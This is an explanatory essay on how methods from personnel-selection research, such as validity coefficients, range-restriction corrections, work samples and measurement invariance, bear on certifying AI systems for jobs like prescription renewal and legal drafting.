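# Certifying AI systems for professional work with methods from hiring research

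## What a professional certificate claims and how the claim is tested

In professional certification, a professional body or government agency decides who may do a skilled job. It sets a standard, tests candidates against it and vouches for those who pass. Until recently every candidate was a person, but companies now offer AI systems for some of the same jobs, such as renewing prescriptions and drafting legal claims. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Those deciding whether to certify such a system can draw on about a century of hiring research, in which psychologists have measured how well exams, trial tasks and trial periods predict people's later job performance.

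When an AI system passes a licensing exam, people often ask whether it may do the job. This question mixes permission with prediction. Permission comes from the law and the employer, and a good score does not confer it. Predicting how well the system will do the job requires evidence about how well a pass predicts later work.

### Certificate, licence and the employer's approval

A certificate is an organisation's statement that a named system or person meets a standard for a defined job. A licence is legal permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016) makes much the same distinction for American workers. Government agencies award licences, while professional organisations and other nongovernmental bodies award certifications, which the law does not require.

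Surgeons can hold both a state licence and a certificate from the American Board of Surgery. The licence allows them to operate in that state without the certificate, according to NREMT's *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure*, a guide from the US registry of emergency medical technicians. The certificate alone does not allow them to operate. The state also limits a licence to a scope of practice, meaning the tasks that only licence holders may perform.

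Everyday usage is looser than this. Some states call a teacher's credential a certificate even though public schools may not employ a teacher without it. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) classes such credentials as licences. Requirements also vary by state, and dietitians need a licence in Florida but not in New Jersey. The consequence of working without a credential is a better guide than its label. If there is a penalty, the credential is a licence. The penalty is usually justified as protecting the public, but that justification has limits. When a Utah board ordered a hair braider to stop working without a cosmetology licence, a court found that braiding lay outside the board's interest in public protection and let the braider continue.

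An employer's approval is separate from a licence or a certificate. Employers may require either, both or neither, and they can be stricter than the law. A hospital decides which of its licensed surgeons may do which operations, and that decision applies only within the hospital. A law firm can likewise let an AI system draft claims for a lawyer to check and sign, and the system needs no licence for that. Renewing prescriptions with no doctor involved does require legal permission, because the law reserves prescribing to licence holders. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, got the state's permission through a pilot project. A 2026 resolution put before the American Medical Association (AMA) mentions the project. That permission is a kind of licence for one narrow task. The AMA's framework of October 2026 uses "licensure" for AI in this narrow sense, and a footnote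 quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) excludes the wider sense of a licence to practise medicine.

A licence may depend on a certificate, but it usually requires more. Margolis and colleagues write that credentialing bodies typically require an education, a period of supervised experience and one or more exams, which together are meant to establish minimum competence. In many professions, then, passing the exam alone would not earn a person a licence.

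### Exams, work samples and probation

Three kinds of evidence matter most for a certifier, and each has a medical and a legal version.

Most licensing exams are job knowledge tests, which measure what a worker in the job must know. In the United States, doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and lawyers take the bar exam. OPM's *Job Knowledge Tests*, a guide from the US government's personnel office, notes that such a test shows what candidates know on the day but not whether they will master new material. AI researchers have used similar questions to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. MedQA, a popular medical benchmark, takes its multiple-choice questions from the USMLE, and each one describes a patient in a short paragraph.

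In a work sample, the candidate does a standardised piece of the job. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) describes this as testing "what one can do rather than what one knows". For prescription renewals, a certifier could give every candidate the same hundred patient files, plant a dangerous drug interaction or an overdue blood test in some of them, and have pharmacists mark each decision to renew, refuse or refer. For legal drafting, every candidate would write a claim from the same client interview and documents, and experienced lawyers would mark the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

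Supervised probation is real work done under human review for a limited time, and whether it continues depends on the candidate's record. A junior doctor treats real patients while senior doctors check the decisions, and an AI system on probation might propose prescription renewals that a doctor approves one at a time. A trainee lawyer drafts claims for real clients, and a supervising lawyer corrects and signs them. An AI system could take the trainee's place. Probation includes cases that a test designer would not think of, as well as incomplete records and odd requests. However, its results are harder to compare than test results because no two candidates see the same cases, and any mistake the reviewer overlooks reaches a patient or client.

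### The criterion

The body that issues a certificate predicts that the candidate will do a specific job to a specific standard on new cases. To check whether a test supports such predictions, researchers also need a measure of each candidate's actual job performance, which they call the criterion.

A good criterion is hard to find. In the studies that Smith reviewed, it was generally a supervisor's rating, the number of items a worker produced, or success in training, and sometimes salary, sales or promotions. Each of these also reflects things other than good work. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the American society of industrial psychologists, warns that supervisors' ratings vary with how much they like the worker and what they expected of the worker's qualifications. Earnings have problems too. In 1971 Inskeep gave sewing machine operators three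 tests that closely copied their daily work and compared the results with their piece-rate pay. The correlations were −.02, −.06 and −.08, all close to zero. Smith suspects the pay measure was at fault, though Inskeep offered no explanation and the tests may have been poor.

The opposite mistake is to choose a criterion because it resembles the test. Robertson and Kandola, who reviewed 60 work sample tests in 1982, found a median correlation of .75 between one family of decision-making tests and performance in an assessment centre, which is itself a set of simulated tasks. They cautioned that such a figure may show only that the results of two similar tests agree, which would not establish that either test predicts job performance. The same caution applies when a developer supports one AI benchmark by showing that its results agree with those of another.

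A sensible criterion for prescription renewals might be the share of real decisions that independent pharmacists judge correct after seeing the full record. For legal claims, it might be expert ratings of filed documents or the share of those documents that courts reject for defects. Each of these measures covers only part of the job, so the certifier's choice of criterion determines which failures count.

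### Reading a validity coefficient

A validity coefficient is the correlation between test scores and a criterion across a group of people. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants first and measure their performance later. In a concurrent study, they test people already in the job and measure their performance at about the same time, as the American testing organisation ACT (2017) explains in its guide for employers.

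To calculate the correlation between test scores and job performance, researchers express each person's test score as the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above or below the group's average. They do the same for job performance, multiply each person's two figures together, and average the products over the group. The result lies between −1 and 1. Zero means that a straight line through the scores doesn't help predict performance, and 1 means that it predicts performance perfectly.

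*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an average coefficient of .40 for job knowledge tests in people. Squaring it gives .16, so test scores account for 16% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in performance. The other 84% comes from everything the test misses. A candidate who scores one standard deviation above average will, on the best estimate, perform 0.4 of a standard deviation above average. Among people with identical scores, the standard deviation of performance is still √.84, or about 92%, of that in the whole group.

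A more concrete reading splits the group at the median twice, once by score and once by performance. If both measures follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share of upper-half scorers who turn out to be upper-half performers is

½ + arcsin(r) / π,

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For r = .40 this comes to about 63 in 100. Tossing a coin would give 50.

| Validity coefficient | Share of variance in performance | Upper-half performers among 100 upper-half scorers |
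|---|---|---|
| .20 | 4% | 56 |
| .30 | 9% | 60 |
| .40 | 16% | 63 |
| .50 | 25% | 67 |
| .60 | 36% | 70 |

An employer who hires hundreds of people can gain a lot from 63 instead of 50, because the small advantage repeats with every hire. It is much less reassuring to a body that has to vouch for one particular candidate. Certification also depends on whether a candidate is good enough, which a correlation doesn't show because it only describes how people perform relative to one another. If every worker in a study made twice as many mistakes, the validity coefficient would stay the same.

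### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. A test is reliable if a candidate who takes it again gets about the same score, and a rating is reliable if two supervisors who watch the same worker roughly agree. A reliable measurement can still be irrelevant. For example, a word count of a draft claim is perfectly reliable but provides very little information about the claim.

Low reliability limits how high validity can be, because no test can predict the random part of a supervisor's rating. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability. Suppose a test correlates .31 with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings have a reliability of .60. The square root of .60 is about .77, so the corrected correlation is .40. Researchers do not correct for noise in the test, because the employer will have to use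 the test with that noise.

A second correction is for range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when the candidates studied differ less than the full pool does. A firm that hires only high scorers can later study only high scorers, and among them the test seems to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues define operational validity as the validity coefficient after correction for unreliable performance ratings and, where justified, for range restriction. A range restriction correction that does not fit the study inflates the coefficient.

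AI systems raise an additional reliability issue because the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. A single exam therefore gives only one of a range of possible scores, but a certifier can at least measure that range by running the exam many times.

### Construct validity

A validity coefficient can show that a test predicts an outcome without showing why. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists use "construct" for something, such as intelligence or clinical judgement, that a tester cannot observe directly and has to infer from answers.

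Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, applied the idea to AI exams. They reasoned that if MedQA measures medical knowledge, models that rank high on it should also rank high when they apply the same knowledge to real patients. They matched each question to ten hospital notes in which the decision involved the same drug or diagnosis, and ran several models on both. GPT-4 beat Llama 3 on the exam questions, with 71% correct against 54%, but on the notes Llama 3 got 48% right and GPT-4 got 28%. Someone choosing between them by exam score alone would have picked the model that did worse on the notes. Both models are old now, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

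Part of the problem may be the exam's format. MedQA provides a list of possible answers and a tidy description of the patient, while real records provide neither. When the researchers added more answer choices, every model's score fell, which suggests that the short list accounted for some of the original score. MedQA also puts more weight on diagnosis and less on treatment than real practice does, which makes it an odd choice of evidence for a system that only renews treatments.

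### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell applied to hiring an older distinction from testing theory, between signs and samples, which helps organize these kinds of evidence. A test can serve as a sign of some trait that the tester thinks matters for the job, such as intelligence or conscientiousness, or as a sample of the behaviour the job requires. They thought psychologists relied too much on signs, and advised employers to look first for examples of the required behaviour in the applicant's past work and, if there were none, to set a work sample or simulation.

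Campion's 1972 study compared both approaches among maintenance mechanics at a food company. For the sample, the mechanics installed pulleys and belts, repaired a gearbox, aligned a motor and fitted a bushing while an examiner scored each step. For the signs, they took written tests of general ability and mechanical comprehension. Supervisors' evaluations served as the criterion. Scores on the practical tasks correlated significantly with all three things the supervisors rated, and none of the written tests did. A single study of one trade is weak evidence, but Sackett and colleagues also favored samples after pooling the much larger body of later research.

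Smith gives several possible reasons. A real task uses several abilities in the combination the job requires, whereas separate tests of each ability miss how they interact. A real task also shows working habits. Another possibility is that work samples mostly detect experience, and so favour people who have done the job before over people who could learn to do it well.

The three kinds of evidence differ in the length of the inference from test to job. Probation involves the shortest one, from work done last month to similar work next month. A work sample adds the assumption that the candidate will behave on the job as they did on the set task. An exam involves the longest inference. Its questions sample the knowledge that the job requires, but a licensing board reads a good score largely as a sign that a doctor who knows the right answers will probably also find the one important line in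 a long record, ask for the missing test result and notice when a request looks wrong. That inference relies on how knowledge and conduct go together in humans. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that medical exams work for language models as they do for doctors.

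## What hiring research found about exams, work samples and trial periods

Hiring research shows that a shorter inference from test to job does not always make for a better prediction of performance. In the most recent full comparison, job knowledge tests predict performance slightly better on average than work samples, even though the inference from an exam to the job is longer. Trial periods involve the shortest inference, but the comparison gives no figure for them because the reviewers did not trust the one they found.

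These averages come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies because most validity studies are small. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the usual number of employees per study at 40 to 70. With 50 employees and a true correlation of .30, about one study in three would find a correlation below .17 or above .43 by chance alone. Until the late 1970s most psychologists thought such differences were real, and concluded that a test might work in one firm and fail in the next for reasons too subtle to detect.

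### The 1998 estimates and their revision

Schmidt and Hunter summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing workers, and their table became the field's standard reference. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the meta-analyses behind it, added newer ones and lowered most of the figures. The table below draws on a side-by-side comparison that Sackett and colleagues published in 2023. The figures are average operational validities, and the last column gives the range for the middle 80% of settings.

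| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 to .21 |
| Job try-out | .44 | none | none |

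In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions, usually derived from an analysis of the job, and score each answer. General mental ability tests measure reasoning and learning without reference to any particular job. The figure for these tests may be even lower today. Sackett and colleagues cite a 2022 conference poster that pooled 113 studies from this century and arrived at .23. The data behind the 1998 figure were at least 50 years old and came largely from manufacturing, where performance meant the quantity and quality of a worker's output. Employers now also count teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on reasoning.

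Schmidt and Hunter estimate that among people in the same managerial or professional job, the standard deviation of output is about 48% of the average worker's output. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on a test with a validity of .54, the figure in the 1998 table, should therefore produce about 26% more than average. With the lower figure of .33, the expected gain is 16%, which an employer would still want.

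The ranges matter as much as the averages. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but their validity is below .18 in a tenth of settings and above .66 in another tenth. Part of this spread arises because some employers design their tests carefully and train the people who score them, while others take shortcuts. Studies also define job performance differently, and many do not say how. Sackett and colleagues advise cautious employers to compare the low ends of the ranges as well as the averages. At the low end, work samples (.21) and job knowledge tests (.23) are almost equal, and both are higher than structured interviews (.18). A certifier has particular reason to look at the low end, because its own exam may not perform as well as the average one.

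### Why the estimates fell

For ability tests and interviews, most of the fall comes from undoing a correction for range restriction. If an employer has hired people on the strength of their test scores, a researcher can estimate what the correlation would be among all applicants with the formula

r′ = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

Here r is the correlation in the sample, and U is the standard deviation of test scores in the full pool divided by their standard deviation in the sample. Suppose r is .30 and applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as employees' scores, so U is 1.5. The numerator is .45, the denominator is √(1 + .09 × 1.25), or 1.055, and the corrected correlation is .43. If both groups' scores spread equally widely, U is 1 and the correlation stays at .30.

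The size of the correction then depends on U, which researchers rarely know. They need applicants' scores to calculate it, and about 80% of validity studies are concurrent studies, which have none. Meta-analysts therefore took an average U from the few studies that supplied one and applied it to the rest. In the meta-analysis behind the 1998 interview figures, 14 of 245 studies supplied a value. Applying their average of 1.47 raised the estimated validity of structured interviews from .37 to .51.

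Sackett and colleagues argue that a U from predictive studies is far too large for concurrent ones. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is only .60 of the original, so U is 1.67. Employees in a concurrent study were hired in some other way, perhaps through an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview and test scores correlate. If the correlation is .50 and the employer hired the top half of interviewees, the standard deviation of test scores is √(1 − .50² × (1 − .60²)), or .92, of the original, and U is only 1.09. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above .50 between different kinds of selection method, and most were well below it.

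The ability figure shows how much the choice of U can change an estimate. It came from 515 studies of a test battery that the US Employment Service developed to match people to jobs. For jobs of medium complexity, the average observed correlation with supervisors' ratings was .28. Correcting for the unreliability of the ratings raised it to .36. The psychologist John Hunter had no applicant data, so he combined the employees from all the jobs and treated them as the applicants for each one. That gave a U of 1.5 and a final figure of .51. A U of 1.5 would be right only if employers had been very selective and had hired people on something that correlated at .80 or more with the ability test. A later set of 264 studies from the same programme gave a U of 1.06.

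The validity estimate for work samples fell the most, by .21. Range restriction did not cause the drop, because Schmidt and Hunter had not corrected their .54 for it, as the data did not allow this. Their figure was based on a narrative review from 1974, before meta-analysis existed. The revision instead uses Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005). *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity* rechecked the studies cited in earlier reviews to see whether their tests really were work samples. It included 54 studies, with an average observed correlation of .26, or .33 after correction for unreliable performance measures. All but one of the studies were concurrent.

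The estimate for job knowledge tests also changed because of better data. Sackett and colleagues traced the old figure to a 1972 report on the petroleum industry and replaced it with a 1993 meta-analysis by Dye, Reck and McDaniel. In the 59 studies that used a test written for the job in question, the average observed correlation was .31. Across all 164 studies it was .22, because some employers had given tests with no connection to the work, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. Dye and colleagues had also corrected for range restriction by assuming, without data, that employers hired the top half of test takers. Sackett and colleagues left out that correction and arrived at an estimate of .40.

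Even the correction for unreliable ratings involves some judgement. The revised table generally uses an assumed reliability of .60, but other researchers have found about .48 for complex jobs, where supervisors agree less about who is doing well. With that value, the observed .31 for job knowledge tests would be corrected to .45 instead of .40, so .40 may be somewhat low for professional work.

### The dispute over range restriction

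Several psychologists think the revision went too far. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue that the correlation between the method an employer used and the test under study could plausibly reach .90, and that it is not unusual for employers to hire 30% of applicants or fewer. They also argue that Sackett and colleagues' method substantially underestimates the effect of restriction.

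*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) adds evidence that restriction differs between kinds of test. Employees' scores have about .90 of the spread of applicants' scores on personality tests, but nearer .70 on ability tests. Putting the .70 figure into the formula would raise the revised ability estimate from .31 to about .42, roughly midway between the rival figures. The paper also cites older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar observed correlations. If applicants' scores were much more restricted in predictive studies, the correlations there should have been lower. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the two designs differ in other ways. For instance, applicants try harder than current employees and have more reason to fake their answers.

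In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, but it usually doesn't, because most studies don't report how the employees were hired. They accept that restriction can be severe in some workplaces but doubt that such workplaces supplied most of the data. They had also tested how much a moderate error would matter. If every study had involved an employer who hired only 5% of applicants, using a method that correlated at .50 with the test, the estimates would rise by .02 on average and by .04 at most. This calculation does not settle the question for anyone who thinks the true correlation was closer to .90.

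Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that employers select for ability even when they give no ability test. They consider education and interviews, which both reflect ability, and people also drift towards jobs that suit their ability. The last point is weaker than it seems, because operational validity concerns the people who apply, and self-selection has already narrowed that group before any employer sees it. Kulikowski's point about job complexity is stronger. The old .51 was for jobs of medium complexity, and the same data gave .58 for professional and managerial jobs and .23 for unskilled ones. The revised .31 averages over all kinds of job. Sackett and colleagues used this average to match the other methods, whose averages also cover all jobs, but it probably makes ability tests look less useful for professional work than they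 are. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) again made the case for using these tests.

Someone setting up a certificate can leave much of this dispute unresolved, because it is mainly about ability tests and interviews. The revised figures for job knowledge tests and work samples are not corrected for range restriction, so both are too low if the critics are right. The gap between .40 for job knowledge tests and .33 for work samples does not show that exams predict better, because the two averages come from different studies of different jobs and their ranges overlap almost completely.

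### Exams used for licensing

Most of this research is about how employers choose among applicants. Evidence is scarcer on the exams that professions use to decide who may practise. Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues (2025) offer some of the first pooled results in *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* They analysed 87 independent samples, 62 of which had data on job performance, and found an average operational validity of .30. The average was .47 for tests that employers used for hiring or promotion, .31 for tests given only for research, and .21 for certification tests. With a validity of .47, about 66 of every 100 people who score in the upper half on the test also perform in the upper half on the job, compared with about 57 with a validity of .21.

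The Academy of Management's proceedings contain only an abstract of this work. The abstract does not give the number of certification samples or describe the corrections, so the .21 is provisional. It is still the figure closest to a certifier's situation, and it could be so low for several reasons.

One possible cause is breadth. A bar exam covers the law in general, while a lawyer may spend a whole career on leases. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average of .36 for tests written for a specific job and .21 for tests covering a whole occupation, the same figure as for certification. Those last two groups probably overlap a good deal. If breadth is the main cause, a certifier can address it by writing a narrower exam for a narrower job.

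Range restriction may contribute too, because people who fail a licensing exam do not practise, so they have no job performance to measure. If an exam excludes the lowest-scoring fifth of candidates, U is about 1.31, and a correlation of .21 among those who passed would correspond to .27 among everyone who sat the exam. That would close only a small part of the gap, and the published .21 may already include this correction.

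The purpose of a licensing exam also makes a high correlation less likely. Its designers want to separate barely competent candidates from incompetent ones, so many questions may be too easy to distinguish a good practitioner from an excellent one. Candidates usually take the exam at the start of their careers, and much of what they know will have changed by the time anyone measures their work. The .47 figure may also be somewhat inflated, because a supervisor who knows that an employee did well on a promotion test may rate that employee's work more generously.

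According to the same abstract, differences in job knowledge fully accounted for the relation between general ability and job performance. This fits the view that able people do better work largely because they learn more about the job. A certifier that tests job knowledge directly may therefore lose little by leaving out a general ability test.

Licensing is meant to protect the safety of patients and clients, and supervisors' ratings are a weak substitute for measuring it. A few studies have measured it more directly. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) examined about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2009. The patients had heart attacks or congestive heart failure, and their doctors had trained at medical schools outside the United States. The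 study compared deaths in hospital with the doctors' scores on the clinical knowledge part of the USMLE, adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and between hospitals. Each additional standard deviation on the exam, roughly 20 points, went with a 4% lower risk of death. If 50 of every 1,000 patients die, a 4% lower risk would mean two fewer deaths.

The difference is small for any one doctor, but across a health system it would mean many lives. All the doctors had passed, so the study also shows that differences among passing scores are informative, and reporting only pass or fail omits them. The study cannot show that knowledge caused the difference, because it did not assign patients to doctors at random, and doctors with high scores may also be more careful or have better colleagues.

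*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) compared how often state authorities publicly disciplined lawyers who had taken the bar exam and lawyers who had been admitted without it. Some American states used to let graduates of certain law schools practise without taking the exam, an arrangement known as diploma privilege. Four states abolished it in the 1980s, which allowed Rozema to compare lawyers who had entered under each rule. Discipline rates were similar for the first ten years of their careers. After that, lawyers who had taken the exam were disciplined slightly less often, and after twenty years the difference was larger but still modest.

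Norcini and colleagues asked whether doctors with higher scores do better, whereas Rozema asked whether requiring the exam changes the outcome for the public. Rozema's question is closer to what a licensing body needs to know, and the answer is less encouraging. The timing of the effect is also odd, because if the exam kept out people who did not know enough law, the benefit should appear early, when lawyers have little experience to make up for what they lack. However, public discipline is a crude measure. It is rare and often imposed for neglect or dishonesty, and a lawyer can give bad advice for years without being disciplined. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the exam improves the quality of ordinary legal work.

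### Trial periods

The .44 for trial periods in the 1998 table refers to what Schmidt and Hunter call job try-out, a supervised probation that typically lasts six to eight months. The employer hires people with minimal screening and dismisses those who do not reach a standard set in advance.

Sackett and colleagues traced the .44 figure for job try-outs to the same 1972 petroleum industry report that had supplied the old figure for job knowledge tests. They could not find out how many studies or workers the figure covered, how the trials ran or how much the results varied, so they excluded job try-outs from their comparison. They also set aside the 1998 figure for ratings by co-workers, .49, which might otherwise have served as related evidence, because many of the supervisor ratings behind it measured traits such as industriousness and emotional adjustment rather than job performance.

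Even if the .44 is accurate, part of the correlation may reflect a supervisor's consistency rather than the worker's performance. If the same supervisor supplied both ratings, an opinion formed during the trial may have persisted a year later, whatever the worker had done since. Without a description of the procedure, nobody can tell whether the same person supplied both.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a short record of work can be very informative. In a 1988 study by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, supermarket cashiers' speed in one week correlated at .80, on average, with their speed in another. An average over four weeks had a reliability of .95. But scanning groceries is an easy case because the work hardly varies, a machine can count it, and a cashier handles thousands of items a week. In a six-month trial, a doctor or lawyer might see only a handful of difficult cases, which are the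 ones that matter most.

Time spent in a job is a poor substitute for a record of how well someone did it. The revised estimate of the correlation between years of relevant experience before hiring and job performance is .07, which makes experience close to useless as a predictor. The 1998 estimate was higher, at .18, partly because it measured whether people who had been in their current job longer performed better. A trial that candidates complete simply by staying to the end would probably predict performance about as poorly as years of experience do.

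Schmidt and Hunter also describe a problem with trial periods that a validity coefficient would not show. In their experience, supervisors dislike dismissing marginal workers, and many gradually lower the standard to avoid it. Schmidt and Hunter offer no data on how often this happens. Where it does, nearly everyone passes, even if the supervisor privately judges each worker accurately, and the employer has paid for months of poor work by people it barely screened. The worst performers would probably lose their jobs even if there were no formal trial, so a trial is worth its cost mainly if it catches the marginal workers, whom supervisors are most reluctant to dismiss.

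## Which findings about people apply to AI systems

The usual argument for accepting an AI system's exam pass is that exams predict job performance in people, so a system that passes the exam can do the job. This is a transfer argument because it applies findings about people to AI systems.

The first step is true but weak, since exams leave most of the differences in performance unexplained even among people. The second step is hard to dispute. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The highest score was 94.8% on 839 questions. On the medical exam, one model answered 202 of 203 questions correctly, while the average candidate got 65% right. Similar questions may have appeared in the training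 data, but the models passed, and newer models have since replaced them.

The conclusion follows only if a given score also predicts the same quality of work in an AI system as in a person. This premise can go unstated when the candidate is a person, because the validity studies were about people, but when the candidate is an AI system, the argument depends mostly on it.

### Ranking people and judging one system

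A validity coefficient only compares candidates with one another, so a certifier cannot use it to work out how often a particular system gets a prescription renewal wrong. For human candidates, licensing boards can rely on experience, because they have seen generations of doctors pass at around the same score and know roughly how such doctors practise. They have no comparable record for AI systems, so they do not know whether a cut score that separates safe human candidates from unsafe ones would do the same for AI systems.

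Researchers could try to calculate a validity coefficient for AI systems, but they would first have to decide which group to calculate it across. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the field has not agreed whether a model counts as one individual or as a population of possible answers. One public ranking lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, so they provide much less evidence than 4,500 people would.

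### Abilities that people acquire together

A medical licensing exam leaves out most of what a doctor does, which works because candidates have usually learned the rest before they take it. Someone who can answer a question about drug interactions has probably spent years reading patient records, talking to patients and being corrected by senior doctors. Examiners also assume basic skills, such as noticing that two documents name different patients. As Alaa and colleagues note, examiners refined these tests over decades by observing how people performed. They have little reason to ask a question that every human candidate gets right, because it doesn't help to distinguish between candidates.

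A language model learns from text and may acquire knowledge without the habits and basic skills that accompany it in people. In 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. Sühr and colleagues use this incident to warn against treating a passed bar exam as a reason to trust such systems. Bar examiners have little reason to test for invented precedents, since few human candidates would produce them.

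*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) compared six chatbots with school students on a chemistry test. On a question about the conservation of matter, 98% of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 48% of the students'. On a question that required reading a picture of particles in a solution, the chatbots scored 48% and the students 92%. The chatbots also did badly when the wording only implied a necessary assumption. Some of the models were already old at the time, and newer ones may have closed these gaps. Still, a student and a chatbot with the same total score could have had very different weaknesses.

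### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call a test measurement invariant if its scores mean the same thing in two groups. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition, which the psychometrician Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Here X is the test score, ξ is the ability that the test should measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation requires that candidates of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. A maths question in complicated English fails this requirement if immigrants get it wrong more often than native speakers who are equally good at maths.

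Researchers cannot observe ability directly, so they match candidates by their scores on the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues ran each of their six chatbots 20 times. They compared the chatbots' answers with those of 931 students on 22 chemistry questions, and with those of more than 4,800 applicants on 40 questions from a university entrance exam. For each question, they used a candidate's score on all the other questions to predict whether the candidate would answer correctly. Knowing whether the candidate was a person or a chatbot improved the prediction for 10 of the chemistry questions and 10 of the entrance exam questions.

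The researchers tested how often the method raised false alarms by putting randomly chosen people in the chatbots' place and repeating the analysis 50 times. The entrance exam produced no false alarms, but one of the 10 chemistry questions was unreliable. A more serious weakness is that repeated runs of one chatbot are not independent, so the study has closer to six AI candidates than 120.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues asked whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. They used 12 configurations, each combining a model with a prompt or a level of reasoning effort. Across 828 questions, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at .40 with the share of configurations that did. Some of the mismatch arises because the models got nearly everything right, which leaves little variation to correlate. To account for this, the researchers simulated results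 in which people and models find the same questions hard but the models are better overall, and the correlation was .63. In the real data, every configuration correctly answered 147 questions that most people got wrong, almost three times as many as in the simulation. These results make it harder to interpret a model's score of 95% the way we would interpret a person's, although the study did not formally test invariance.

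Most other comparisons between people and models use personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues examined answers to the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. That trait explained 36% of the variance in answers among 470 people, but only 6% across 100 runs of GPT-4. However, runs of a single model may differ mostly by chance, in which case no trait could explain much of the variance. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models answered a personality questionnaire while imitating particular people, and the questions grouped together as they do in people for some models but not for others.

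Invariance can also fail between languages, even when all the candidates are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, on average, 48% of the questions in a maths benchmark and 32% of those in a general knowledge benchmark functioned differently in other languages than in English. The general knowledge figure for Swahili was 69%. A pass in English is therefore poor evidence of how well a system will serve patients who write in another language.

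These studies undermine the assumption that an exam score means the same for an AI system as it does for a person. None of them shows that AI systems work worse than their scores suggest, and the systems could work better.

### One fault in a thousand copies

Unlike a doctor's certificate, which covers one person, a certificate for an AI system covers every copy of it. Suppose that 2% of the candidates who pass an exam have a blind spot for one dangerous drug interaction, and that each practitioner sees 100 patients a year who are at risk from it. Among 1,000 practitioners with independent weaknesses, about 20 will have the blind spot, and they will see about 2,000 of the 100,000 at-risk patients. If hospitals instead use 1,000 copies of one AI system that had the same 2% chance of having the blind spot, there is a 98% chance that no patient is affected and a 2% chance that all 100,000 are.

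The expected number of patients is 2,000 in both cases. The spread is very different. For N practitioners who each have a probability p of the weakness, the standard deviation of the number who have it is

√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between one practitioner's weakness and another's. With independent practitioners, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 4.4. With identical copies, ρ is 1 and it is 140. Even a correlation of .10 raises it to 44. Human practitioners are not fully independent either, since many learned from the same textbooks, but they are much closer to independence than copies are.

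Shared faults also weaken second opinions. If two doctors each have a 2% chance of the blind spot and their weaknesses are independent, the chance that both have it is 0.04%. With two copies of the same AI system, it is still 2%. A model from another company may help less than expected. In the Spanish study, all 12 configurations, built on models from two companies, missed the same ten questions. If their errors were independent, all 12 would almost never miss even one question together. Some of the ten questions may have depended on images that the researchers did not supply, or had a mistake in the official answer key, so probably fewer than ten reflect faults that the models shared.

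Copies of a model do not always give the same answer. In *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, two early chatbots changed their answers on about 42% of the questions they were asked more than once. A fault that copies share may therefore cause mistakes only some of the time, even in the same kind of case, so one correct answer does not rule it out.

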